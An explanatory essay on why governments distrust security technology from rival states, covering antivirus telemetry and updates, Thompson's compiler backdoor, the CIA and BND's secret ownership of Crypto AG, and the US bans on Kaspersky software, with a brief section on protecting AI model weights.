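# Distrust of security technology supplied by a rival state, from Kaspersky to Nvidia

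## Why the maker of a security product could also spy with it

Governments buy much of their security technology from foreign companies. When the supplier's home country is a rival, they sometimes refuse the technology, insist on inspecting it, or remove what they have installed. In 2024 the United States banned antivirus programs from Kaspersky, a company based in Moscow. British engineers spent years examining network equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. China has turned against American and Israeli security software, and has questioned the American chip designer Nvidia about hidden functions in one of its AI chips. The worry is older than these products. During the Cold War, many governments encrypted their messages on machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that two foreign intelligence services secretly owned.

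A security product can protect only what it can access, so whoever controls it has much of the access a spy would want. Antivirus software is the clearest example.

### The path of one suspicious file

When an office worker clicks on an invoice attached to an email, the antivirus program intercepts the request and reads the file before it opens. It can do this because part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has access to everything on the machine. With fewer rights, the program would be of little use, because malicious software that gained higher rights could hide from it or switch it off.

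The program compares the invoice with its detection rules, which are patterns typical of malicious files. If no rule for a known virus matches but the document tries to start another program, which invoices do not normally do, the antivirus program sends the file, or data about it, to the maker's servers for analysis. Data about a device or its contents that a product sends back to its maker is called telemetry. Kaspersky collects it through the Kaspersky Security Network. According to the *Final Determination* (2024) of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that imposed the ban, the service can collect suspicious files, a device's internet address and physical location, some of the websites its user visits, the applications running on it and the names of user accounts. The indicators that mark a file for upload are proprietary, and Kaspersky can change them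 daily.

If the invoice turns out to be malicious, the maker writes a new rule and sends it to its customers, sometimes with changes to the program itself. Customers' machines usually install these updates without anyone reading them. Each machine checks an update's digital signature against a stored key and accepts the update if the signature is the maker's. That key is a root of trust, meaning a key or component that every later security check relies on and that the user cannot check with the system itself.

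The maker could misuse each of these steps. A rule that searches for a virus could instead search for the code name of a weapon and upload every document that contains it. An update could carry spyware to a single customer, or install a kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely or when a preset condition is met. The Bureau added that the maker could delay new rules for chosen customers, leaving them open to attacks that everyone else's machines block.

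A firewall filters the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Many organisations let theirs decrypt that traffic to look for attacks, so passwords and messages pass through it in readable form. The firewall also gets its rules and code from its maker. Firmware, the built-in program that starts and manages a chip, runs below the operating system. The operating system has to rely on the information firmware provides, and security software running above the firmware has little chance of detecting that someone has altered it.

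### Backdoors that look like mistakes

A backdoor is a deliberately built, undisclosed way past a product's security controls. A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit. The difference is the programmer's intent, which the code does not record.

A login routine should check the length of a password before copying it into memory. Without the check, an attacker can send an overlong password, overwrite the neighbouring memory and perhaps take control of the device. Programmers often forget such checks, and leaving one out on purpose produces the same code. If somebody finds the hole, the company can apologise, fix it and keep selling. An intelligence service that wants to stay hidden therefore has good reason to prefer a plausible mistake to a secret password written into the program. The Bureau raised the possibility that Kaspersky's engineers could get round the company's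 own data policies by designing vulnerabilities into the source code.

A security company could help a government to spy without altering its product. It knows which devices run which software, and its scanning finds flaws that nobody has published. A government that received both kinds of information would know which devices to target and how to break into them. Kaspersky had pointed to its safeguards against malicious code, but the Bureau replied that they did nothing to prevent this kind of sharing.

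### Capability, legal compulsion and proven use

An official who calls a supplier a spying risk may mean that the supplier could spy on its customers, that its government could compel it to, or that it has already done so. People in public disputes treat these claims as one, though each needs different evidence.

Any antivirus company in any country could spy through its product because of how the product is designed, even if the company has no hostile intention. Whether its home government could force it to hand over data or cooperate in secret depends on that country's laws and on how courts and agencies apply them. Proving that a product was used to spy requires evidence that it happened, such as captured code, a record of documents leaving a network, or internal papers.

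The American case against Kaspersky rests on its software's capabilities and the Russian government's power to compel the company's cooperation. The Bureau considered whether someone "can" use the programs against the United States, regardless of how well they catch viruses. Its published decision describes no occasion on which Kaspersky used them this way. The company denies any activity that threatens US national security and says it offered to let an outside party verify its products, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

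A government can reasonably refuse a product on those grounds alone. By the time anyone can prove spying, the documents have been taken, and a clean record covers only the versions already released. But the same test would rule out nearly every foreign security product, including American ones in China. In this case the Bureau narrowed the test by also considering the supplier's government. It held that Russia had already shown the intent and the ability to sabotage American computer systems. This evidence about Russia makes misuse of Kaspersky's access more likely, but it does not show that any took place.

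### What the laws oblige companies to do

Russian law requires companies under Russian jurisdiction to cooperate with the intelligence and police services, including the Federal Security Service (FSB). The Bureau relied for this on a 2017 report that Peter B. Maggs wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security. Maggs discussed Federal Law No. 40-FZ and a 1995 law "On Operational-Investigative Activity", No. 144-FZ. He read the second law as meaning that a company such as Kaspersky may have to install equipment that the FSB supplies for obtaining information stored on computers. Kaspersky did not dispute that it must comply with FSB requests. The Bureau inferred that Russia could also order the company to send altered code to customers abroad, which goes further than a duty to assist and to house equipment.

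The Chinese provision that foreign governments cite most is Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of June 2017. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) translates it as requiring that every organisation and citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Under Article 14, intelligence agencies "may demand" the support they need. The full text, *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017), also sets formal limits. It requires agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations (Article 8), forbids them to exceed their powers (Article 19) and lets anyone report abuses (Article 27). Obstruction can bring up to fifteen days' detention or, if it amounts to a crime, prosecution (Article 28).

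These limits may be of little use to a company that wants to refuse. Tanner points out that the law does not define "intelligence", distinguish obstructing an agency from merely failing to help it, or provide a procedure for suspending an improper demand. The drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist, but they kept "organizations", and officials can still approach a company's staff as citizens. The NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that Chinese security laws may also compel Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist. A separate statute, the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), does name enterprises, but their duty under it is defensive. They must guard against espionage and maintain national security, according to China Daily's English text.

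Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is narrower and more closely regulated. It lets agencies require American communications and cloud providers to hand over the calls, emails and internet communications of non-Americans the agencies believe are abroad, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A special court approves the scope of collection once a year, and the agencies don't need a warrant for each foreign target. They can also compel access to the internet's "backbone", the main lines that carry traffic between networks, according to Grayer's *FISA* (2026). The section lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to extend it. Collection still continues under a March court order that authorises it until March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court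 Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

American companies have more room to resist. Tanner mentions many suits in US federal courts against intelligence requests and the secrecy orders that come with them. In November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, argued that Congress should renew Section 702 soon so that internet companies do not refuse to comply, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Section 702 also affects some suppliers of security technology more than others. A company that only sells chips may have no communications to hand over, while one that stores customers' uploaded files on American servers looks much more like a cloud provider.

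This does little to reassure a buyer in Beijing or Moscow. The dispute in Congress is about requiring a warrant to search Americans' data, but Section 702 exists to target foreigners abroad. A government can also get a supplier's help without a statute, by bribing an employee or buying the company.

### Thompson's compiler

A supplier under suspicion often offers to show its source code, the text that its programmers write. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why that cannot settle the matter in his 1983 Turing Award lecture, published in August 1984 (dates from Coffee, 2004, *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*). Before a computer can run source code, a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer executes. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a backdoor placed in the compiler.

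Thompson began with a program that prints its own source code, along with any amount of other material included in it. He then showed that a compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. The C compiler is itself written in C. To make the compiler recognize a new symbol for the vertical tab character, he first had to write the character's number, 11, into the source and compile that. Once he had installed the new compiler, he could replace the number with the symbol. The 11 no longer appeared in the source, but each compiler binary passed it on to the next.

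The attack uses the same inheritance. Thompson altered the compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and, while translating it, added a second password of his choosing. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added another alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the result. He compiled this version, installed the binary and deleted the alterations from the source. An inspector would now find clean source code for both programs, but compiling them would still produce a login program that accepts Thompson's password. He added that the trick would work in any program that handles other programs, down to the microcode inside a processor, where a well-placed one would be "almost impossible to detect".

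Thompson confirmed that he carried out this attack inside his own organisation, according to thaliaarchi's notes in *Trusting Trust*. A colleague in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The department rebuilt it from lower-level code, which accidentally stopped the compiler from passing on the backdoor. The growth came from a mistake in the backdoor that a more careful author would not have made.

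A reader's note in an annotated copy of Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* points to a partial countermeasure from a later doctoral dissertation. The inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independently developed compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect binary bit by bit. A match rules out Thompson's attack unless the second compiler contains the same alteration. The inspector needs the complete source, a build process that gives identical results every time, and at least one tool from someone else they trust. Inspectors of foreign equipment face a related task called binary equivalence, which means proving that the program on a device came from the source code they read.

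Testing the finished product cannot rule out a backdoor either. Suppose a backdoor opens only when it receives one particular 128-bit number. There are 2^128 such numbers, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a laboratory trying a billion every second would need roughly 10^22 years to try them all. A search that finds no backdoor may have looked in the wrong place, and the next update can replace everything the testers examined.

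### The same access around AI models

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

The owner can encrypt that file in storage, but ordinary chips need the weights in readable form to compute an answer, so protection has to extend to the running system. Monitoring software on the servers needs kernel rights to catch an intruder reading the memory. Network equipment has to inspect or meter outgoing traffic to stop a terabyte from leaking out slowly. Confidential computing keeps data and code encrypted or isolated in use so that the machine's operator cannot read them. This removes the need to trust some of these parties, but the root of trust usually comes from the chip's maker. An AI company that buys any of this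 from a rival country puts the supplier in a position like the antivirus maker's in the invoice example, except that the file within reach contains the whole model.

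## Crypto AG, the cipher-machine maker that two intelligence services owned

Crypto AG, a company near the Swiss town of Zug, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, which used them to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. Rumours that it worked for foreign spies circulated for decades, and they were true. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970 and used it to sell many governments machines whose messages the two agencies could read.

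Most of the evidence comes from the owners' own documents. In February 2020, journalists from the German broadcaster ZDF, the Washington Post and Swiss television published the story together, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, reports that they had obtained a 96-page CIA history of the operation and an oral history compiled by German intelligence officers.

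The journalists printed only selected passages, so the Swiss parliamentary inquiry that followed is an important check. The GPDel, the committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, read the whole CIA history, questioned 32 current and former federal officials and searched old intelligence files. The committee had no doubt that the history was genuine, but found its passages about Switzerland often imprecise and sometimes wrong (GPDel, *Fall Crypto AG*, 2020). The CIA has neither confirmed nor denied holding documents on the company, according to The Black Vault's *Crypto AG*.

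### From a handshake to a purchase

The company's founder, the Swedish engineer Boris Hagelin, had designed the US Army's portable cipher machine of the Second World War. After the war many countries used his equipment, and American codebreakers could read messages from most of them. Around 1950, when Hagelin was developing a much stronger model, the CX-52, his friend William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, proposed that he sell secure machines only to approved countries. Hagelin kept to an unwritten understanding until 1960, when the CIA turned it into a written licence. The CIA paid him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. The fullest account of what followed Friedman's proposal is Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by two Dutch specialists who advised the journalists on technical matters.

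At first the Americans only kept strong machines away from certain countries. In the mid-1960s the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, began designing ciphers for Crypto AG. The agency could then put breakable machines into foreign ministries that believed they were buying strong ones.

The BND bought the shares in June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million, and passed half of them to the CIA eight days later. A Liechtenstein law firm concealed the ownership without knowing who the owners were. The German manufacturer Siemens advised Crypto AG on its products and was ready to pose as the owner if anyone asked. Most employees did not know that intelligence services owned the company. The BND sold its half to the CIA in 1994, and the CIA owned the company until its break-up in 2018.

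### A cipher that only looks random

An electronic cipher machine uses a secret key to produce a long stream of bits, then flips each bit of the message wherever the stream has a 1. A receiver with the same key produces the same stream and reverses the flips. An eavesdropper who can predict the stream can read the message.

Crypto AG's electronic machines produced their streams with shift registers, which are rows of cells that each hold one bit. At every step the bits move one place along, the last one leaves as output, and the machine fills the empty cell by adding up the bits in chosen positions. With 16 cells and well-chosen positions, the output runs for 2^16 − 1 = 65,535 bits before it repeats, and it contains almost equal numbers of zeros and ones. But anyone who knows the positions can calculate the whole stream from 16 consecutive bits. Guessing three or four characters of a teleprinter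 message, such as a standard greeting, reveals those bits.

Real machines combined registers in more complicated ways and took far more work to break, but the principle was similar. A designer can leave a regularity in the stream that ordinary statistical tests miss but that greatly shortens the search for someone who knows about it. Peter Jenks of the NSA first tried this on the mechanical CX-52. Customers could set that machine up so badly that its sequence soon repeated, which made it easy to break. Jenks lengthened the sequence but gave it a predictable motion that he could attack. Crypto AG advertised the new version as more secure, and customers ordered many.

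The machines therefore did encrypt messages, and an outsider who intercepted one would have found it hard to decipher. The NSA and its German counterpart still had to collect the traffic and compute the solution. Crypto Museum found that only one model, a voice encryptor, sent the secret key along with each message, although some later press reports claimed that the machines did this in general. The company also sold strong versions to favoured governments, and the American agencies agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different advice on secure use.

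### Why the customers' tests did not expose it

A buyer who checked that the machine decrypted correctly and that its output looked random would have found nothing wrong. Some customers had mathematicians who examined the machines more closely. By 1976 the Italians and the Egyptians had found the weakness in the H-460. In 1979 the Argentine navy found another in the newer HC-500 series, which a Crypto AG engineer had already shown he could break with just 100 characters of known text.

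The company responded to such complaints by fitting a new cipher that was harder to break but that the NSA could still read with more computing power. From around 1980 it could also send Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whom the owners had recruited. He discussed the old weaknesses with customers, explained that the ciphers dated from before his time and promised to fix them. The replacement cipher withstood the attack that customers had learned to use, but the agencies could read it as easily as before. Customers who found a flaw could not tell from it who had put it there, so they let the same people replace the cipher.

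In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had ordered weaknesses built into machines for export. The Swiss army's signals office tested a machine, but only after obtaining a suitable one from a neighbouring country in 1982. The GPDel found in the files that the office concluded a year later that it could neither prove nor conclusively refute the accusation. The office had noticed that the machine's circuits did not match the description in the user documentation, but that could also have been an error.

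### What the agencies read

According to figures Crypto Museum took from the leaked papers, in 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 percent of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and would have read 29 percent or less without Crypto AG. By about 1980 it could read 96 percent of the intercepted traffic from the company's electronic machines, but only 7 percent from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor that refused to cooperate. The CIA had reason to make the operation look good in its own history, and the 29 percent is an estimate of a hypothetical case, but the gap between the two Swiss makers is harder to dismiss.

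Iran was the most productive target. In 1988 the agencies decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90 percent of the country's total. When American troops invaded Panama in 1989, decrypted messages showed that its ruler, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices Without Realizing the CIA Owned the Company* (2020) describes how the South American dictatorships that hunted down their opponents together in the 1970s also relied on the machines. This raises the question of how much American officials knew about those killings at the time.

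Other governments also learned to exploit the weakness. During the Falklands War of 1982, British codebreakers read Argentine messages with help from the Dutch navy, which had its own way of breaking the machines. Swiss intelligence learned in autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG and set out to break the company's weakened export machines. It later obtained the technical details with American consent. A compromised supplier may expose its customers to more governments than the one that arranged the flaw.

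### The arrest of Hans Bühler

Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's top salesmen, flew to Tehran in March 1992, and Iran arrested him for spying, bribery, illegal contacts and drinking alcohol. None of the charges concerned rigged machines. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably taken him as a bargaining chip for an Iranian whom Switzerland had just arrested. Iran set bail at $1 million, which the company could not raise. The CIA agreed to pay half, but the White House refused, so the BND paid all of it.

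Bühler came home in January 1993 after nine months in prison. Crypto AG dismissed him two months later, against the wishes of its owners, who thought it safer to keep him on staff. He began telling reporters that the machines contained backdoors, and in March 1994 he said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND was behind the company.

The Swiss federal police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the firm, but only two of them could describe any alleged manipulation. The police traced the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital. By then Swiss foreign intelligence knew who owned Crypto AG, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company. The police closed their inquiry in 1995 without identifying the owners. The justice minister sent their final report to the defence minister that year, but Swiss foreign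 intelligence had withheld the owners' identity from the defence minister. In 1997 the police gave the company, at its request, a letter summarising their inconclusive results. According to Swissinfo, the ministers in office when the parliamentary committee reported in 2020 had learned of the affair only in autumn 2019.

The scandal alarmed the Germans into leaving the operation, but many customers stayed. Bühler had no technical proof, and the company attributed such stories to disgruntled former employees. Earlier scares better show what governments were weighing. After the Falklands War, the Argentines suspected their machines and summoned Widman to Buenos Aires. He blamed their old analogue voice scramblers and assured them that nobody had broken the digital equipment, and they kept buying it. Chile threatened to switch to an American maker until Widman told it that the American firm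 would not get an export licence. Egypt did leave, but for an Austrian company that the BND also controlled.

A government that wanted to stop depending on foreign suppliers had to build its own machines, as Iraq did under Saddam Hussein. Several other governments were doing the same by the late 1980s, and Crypto AG's profits were already falling before Bühler's arrest, so it is hard to tell how many customers the scandal drove away. Strong encryption in ordinary software eventually did the company more harm. The US government tried to limit the spread of such encryption with export restrictions and the Clipper chip, which would have openly given it access to keys.

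### Who was protected by distrust

The Soviet Union and China avoided Crypto AG's machines, and neither is on the lists of targets that Crypto Museum compiled from the leaked documents. Both had good reason to suspect a Western supplier, and avoiding the machines kept their messages out of this operation.

They also had alternatives. The Soviet Union had replaced all its cipher systems in 1948 and supplied new ones to North Korea, which left the Americans unable to read North Korean messages during the Korean War. Other governments were just as suspicious but gained little from it. Türkiye, which probably expected a Siemens machine to be insecure, turned it down and wanted more of the model that NATO used. The NSA, Dutch intelligence and the manufacturer, Philips, gave it a version that looked like the NATO machine but produced messages the Americans could read.

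Switzerland, by contrast, checked what it bought. The GPDel concluded that Crypto AG had never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who had the expertise to test them and could influence their design. For this reason, the committee recommended relying on domestic suppliers. But a second Swiss company, which Crypto Museum identifies as Omnisec, had sold insecure equipment to the Swiss government, including its intelligence services, so buying from a domestic supplier did not guarantee security. Huitema (2020) noted in *'The intelligence coup of the century'*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that buying from a neutral country is no guarantee against interference by the CIA.

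The Soviet Union and China would have avoided any Western cipher machine, including a secure one from Gretag, so their caution is not evidence that either had discovered the operation. A state that refuses every foreign product will be right to refuse the rigged ones, but it won't learn how many were rigged.

### How many others there might be

Crypto AG proves that intelligence services have secretly controlled a supplier of security technology, and people who distrust a foreign supplier often cite it for that reason. It is poor evidence of how often this happens, because it is not a random example. The agencies wanted the company because it dominated the market, and the public knows the details because someone leaked an unusually complete record.

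Successful operations stay hidden, so the known cases must be an undercount. The size of the undercount depends on the share of operations that come to light, which nobody knows. Suppose 100 companies supply some kind of security technology and the public has learned that one was compromised. The best estimate is two compromised companies if half of all such operations come to light, and twenty if one in twenty does.

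The same unknown determines how much a clean record should reduce suspicion of a company. Let p be the chance that the company is compromised, judged before looking at its record, and d the chance that a compromise would have become public by now. If nothing has come out, the chance of compromise falls to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). If p is 10 percent, the result is about 5 percent when d is 50 percent, but about 9.5 percent when d is 5 percent.

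Some evidence on Cold War cipher machines goes beyond Crypto AG. Crypto Museum lists 19 makers mentioned in the CIA and BND papers. Western agencies owned three of them and had some control over another 14, which leaves only Gretag and an Australian firm, RanData. A fact sheet that the GPDel received in 2007 likewise described many manufacturers as building in weaknesses for certain customers, with the United States and some of its allies behind the practice. However, the 19 are the firms that interested the agencies, so they are not a representative sample, and "control" covered everything from supplying a cipher to placing an engineer inside the company. The trade was also unusually easy to penetrate, because it had few makers, they needed export licences, and the agencies could offer to help with the licences and the mathematics. The proportion therefore cannot simply be applied to antivirus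 programs or computer chips.

Crypto AG also shows how slowly such secrets can come out. The company's former head of research told the police the essentials in 1977, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun described the minutes of a 1975 meeting between an NSA mathematician and the company's engineers. Confirmation came only in 2020, 43 years after the first report to the police. Anyone who counted only confirmed cases in 2019 would have classed Crypto AG as an honest supplier. Counting rumours would have wrongly implicated Gretag, which Western intelligence smeared because its machines were secure.

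## The American ban on Kaspersky antivirus software

The United States began removing Kaspersky's antivirus programs from civilian agencies in 2017, barred the whole federal government from using them in 2018 and banned their sale to Americans in 2024. It never published proof that the company had spied on a customer. Officials argued that they did not need such proof, and a federal appeals court agreed in the case of the government's own computers. In one known incident, the software copied secret American files to Kaspersky's servers. The company admits this, but accounts conflict on who saw the files and whether Russian spies were using the software to look for them.

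### The 2017 directive and the law that followed

In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge David Tatel (2018) wrote that official alarm about Kaspersky began in early 2017. At a Senate hearing that year, the heads of six American intelligence agencies said they would not install the company's software on their own computers. On 13 September the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, ordered most federal agencies to remove it. Her directive, CISA's *BOD 17-01*, gave them 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to submit a removal plan and 90 days to start carrying it out.

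The law allows such a directive against a threat that is "known or reasonably suspected", according to the Department of Homeland Security's (2017) public notice, so Duke did not have to show that Kaspersky had done anything wrong. Jeanette Manfra, the department's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, told Congress in November that the products met this standard. She pointed to some Kaspersky officials' ties to Russian intelligence, the software's deep access to computers, and Russia's power to compel the company's help.

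The department let Kaspersky reply, but this made little practical difference. The company responded on 10 November, and the department confirmed its decision on 6 December. According to Kaspersky Lab's *Complaint* (2017), an official said a week later that agencies had mostly finished removing the software. Many had not waited for the 90-day mark.

The directive did not cover national security systems, some military and intelligence computers, or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Congress closed these gaps with Section 1634 of the defence act for 2018, which the president signed in December 2017. From 1 October 2018, no part of the federal government could use hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed, even in part.

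### Secret files from a home computer

The directive relied largely on intelligence from Israel, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), a reprint of a New York Times report. Israeli spies had broken into Kaspersky's network in 2014. People briefed on the operation said the Israelis then watched Russian government hackers use the antivirus software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programs. The hackers sent what they found to Russian intelligence. They stole classified documents that a National Security Agency (NSA) employee had taken home. The Israelis gave the NSA screenshots and other records of the searches.

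All the sources were anonymous, and the reporters could not establish whether Kaspersky had taken part. Russian spies might have exploited its systems from outside, or worked inside the company without its executives' knowledge.

According to The Washington Post's *Israel hacked Kaspersky, then tipped off the NSA about what it found*, the Israelis also found NSA hacking tools on Kaspersky's network, and an NSA investigation concluded that the Russian government had the tools. The company denied inappropriate ties to any government. Its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, suggested that the antivirus program had picked up the tools because it identified them as malware, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel tipped off the NSA* (2017).

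Kaspersky Lab gave its full version of events in its *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. In 2014 its analysts were hunting for malware from the Equation Group, their name for the NSA's hackers. That September, their new detection rules began matching files on a computer in the Baltimore area. The owner had a home version of the antivirus program and had left automatic submission of suspicious files switched on, according to the company's *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident*.

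One of the matching files was a compressed archive, and the program uploaded all of it. An analyst found that it contained malware, what looked like the malware's source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst told the chief executive, who had the archive deleted. The company kept only the malware programs and found no sign that the archive had left its network.

Kaspersky Lab offered another explanation for how the secrets might have reached Russia. On 4 October 2014 the computer's owner installed what appeared to be a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. It contained malware that gave outsiders access to the computer, and the company believes the owner must have switched off the antivirus program to run it. Whoever controlled the malware could have taken the documents, but nobody has shown that they did.

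Reporters identified the owner as Nghia Pho, an NSA software developer. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018) linked him to the pirated software that Kaspersky had described. He pleaded guilty to keeping classified material at his home in Maryland between 2010 and March 2015. The Department of Justice's announcement of his sentence, *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*, mentioned neither Kaspersky nor Russia. The case therefore confirms that he took secrets home, but it doesn't show how anyone else obtained them.

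### What the two accounts leave unproven

The discovery of NSA tools on Kaspersky's network fits both accounts. Kaspersky says it kept the malware programs, so an intruder would have found them there even if the company had done nothing improper. The Russian government had the tools, but that does not show how it got them. The company could have handed them over, Russian spies could have taken them from its network, or hackers could have copied them from Pho's infected computer.

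The strongest evidence would be the Israeli screenshots of Russian hackers running searches, but nobody has published them, and even they might be misread. Kaspersky searched its records for rules aimed at classified documents and found none, but it did find a 2015 rule that looked for words such as "secret" and "pass" next to the names of common file types. An analyst had written the rule to detect a spying program that contained these search terms. Someone watching the analyst's screen could have mistaken this for a search of customers' documents. This explanation is plausible, but it does not account for the claim that the searchers sent their findings to Russian intelligence.

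Kaspersky's account also has gaps. The company investigated itself, although it used analysts of non-Russian origin working outside Russia and offered its data for an independent audit. The archive was deleted, so nobody can now inspect it. The company's statement that nothing left its network is also hard to rely on, because it had discovered in 2015 that intruders had been inside that network for months. According to the Anchorage Daily News, the intruders were Israeli and had been copying emails and documents.

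Kaspersky argued that competitors and researchers regularly reverse-engineer its detection rules and would have noticed an improper one. They would probably notice a rule sent to every customer, but could easily miss one sent to a few machines for a day.

In its suit against Section 1634, Kaspersky told the court that Homeland Security officials had testified that they had no conclusive evidence the company had ever helped anyone breach government systems. Kaspersky offered this as a sign of its innocence. But the press reports concerned Pho's private computer, so the officials' testimony does not contradict them.

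Even if Kaspersky's version is entirely true, it supports part of the American argument. An ordinary malware scan brought classified documents to a Russian company, and what happened to them depended on its chief executive. He says he chose to delete them, but the Russian government could have asked him for them first.

### What the appeals court decided

Kaspersky challenged the directive and Section 1634 in separate lawsuits. District Judge Kollar-Kotelly dismissed both in May 2018 in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. Department of Homeland Security*, and the appeals court upheld her decision that November.

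Kaspersky mainly argued that Section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws. The section named Kaspersky, so the judges only had to decide whether it was a punishment. Their most important test compared the burden on the company with the law's stated purpose. They would infer an intention to punish only if the burden was so disproportionate that the purpose was not believable.

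Tatel, writing for the court, weighed a "not insignificant probability" that the products could have compromised federal systems against the size of the harm. He held that Congress did not have to wait for a threat to cause damage that it could prove. He had little patience with the milder measures Kaspersky proposed:

- Congress could have left the matter to officials, who can exclude a company from federal contracts. But that would have stopped only future contracts and left installed software in place.
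- A ban with an expiry date would have protected federal networks less well.
- Letting agencies keep the software if the company left Russia would have replaced one heavy burden with another.
- A general law against all security companies with servers or business in Russia would have treated Kaspersky like its competitors. The court replied that Congress could deal with the most urgent threat first, and that the experts had warned it about Kaspersky.

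The ruling gives the ban only limited support. The judges did not decide whether the allegations were true, and used the hearing records only to establish what Congress had been told. Tatel also called the law "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere" and stressed that private customers could still buy the products, an option the 2024 ban removed. A challenge to the 2024 ban would have to rely on other law, because a government department imposed it and the rule on bills of attainder restrains legislatures.

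### The 2024 ban on sales and updates

The Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's software under a 2019 presidential order that lets it prohibit transactions in information technology with suppliers subject to a "foreign adversary". Kaspersky was the first company it banned under the order. The Justice Department asked for a review in August 2021, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took almost three years to complete it. The Bureau demanded documents from Kaspersky in May 2022, sent it a preliminary decision in October 2023 and received its written defence in January 2024. It announced the ban on 20 June 2024.

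Kaspersky could not make new agreements with American customers from 20 July. From 29 September it could no longer send them program updates or detection rules, or run the Kaspersky Security Network on their machines. Other companies had to stop reselling its software or building it into their own products. The Bureau exempted training, consulting and threat reports that only provide information.

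People who kept using the software faced no penalty, but anyone who helped Kaspersky continue selling it could face a civil fine of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Criminal penalties went up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, according to the law firm Covington.

The Bureau was concerned about Russia's power over the company and the software's deep access to users' computers. It was also concerned that customers might unknowingly install Kaspersky code on sensitive networks, because other companies sold it under their own names.

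Most of the published evidence is about what could happen. The Bureau cited American charges from 2020 against six Russian military intelligence officers to show Russia's hostile intentions. Much of the rest came from Kaspersky's own website, product descriptions and licence agreements. One agreement allowed for a lost-phone service that could locate the device and operate its camera. The Bureau did not cite the NSA files.

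On the same day, the Commerce Department put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) says they were listed "for their cooperation with Russian military and intelligence authorities". This was a more serious accusation, but the department published no facts to support it, so outsiders cannot judge how good the evidence is. A listing requires "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has been involved in harmful activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. That standard is well below the proof a criminal court would need.

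### The safeguards Kaspersky offered

Kaspersky proposed changes to its American operations and staff, but the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that employees abroad, including in Russia, could still log in to the systems that served American customers. The company also said its staff in Russia could see only combined statistics or data that did not identify individuals. The Bureau answered that managers could change this policy at any time. The licence agreements also listed device identifiers and locations among the data collected, and these could identify users.

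Kaspersky then offered technical and operational measures. The Bureau rejected them partly because programmers outside the United States could still leave vulnerabilities in the source code, and partly because they would not stop the company from withholding detection rules. It found that none of the measures for protecting data would be "completely effective". The details are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the risk Kaspersky's best proposal would have removed.

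The company had already tried to reassure customers by launching a transparency programme in October 2017, a few weeks after the Homeland Security directive. It moved the processing of many foreign customers' data, including suspicious files from North America, to Zurich. It also opened centres where governments and business customers could read its source code and detection rules. Visitors could have the program compiled from this source code and compare the result with the version customers downloaded.

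Keeping the data in Switzerland makes it harder for Russian police to seize a server, and compiling the program can reveal differences between the code inspectors read and the program customers run. But neither measure gives much control over live updates.

The day after an inspector approves Kaspersky's antivirus program, the company could send out a rule that makes it collect secret documents. The documents would go to a server in Zurich, but an engineer with the right login could read them from Moscow.

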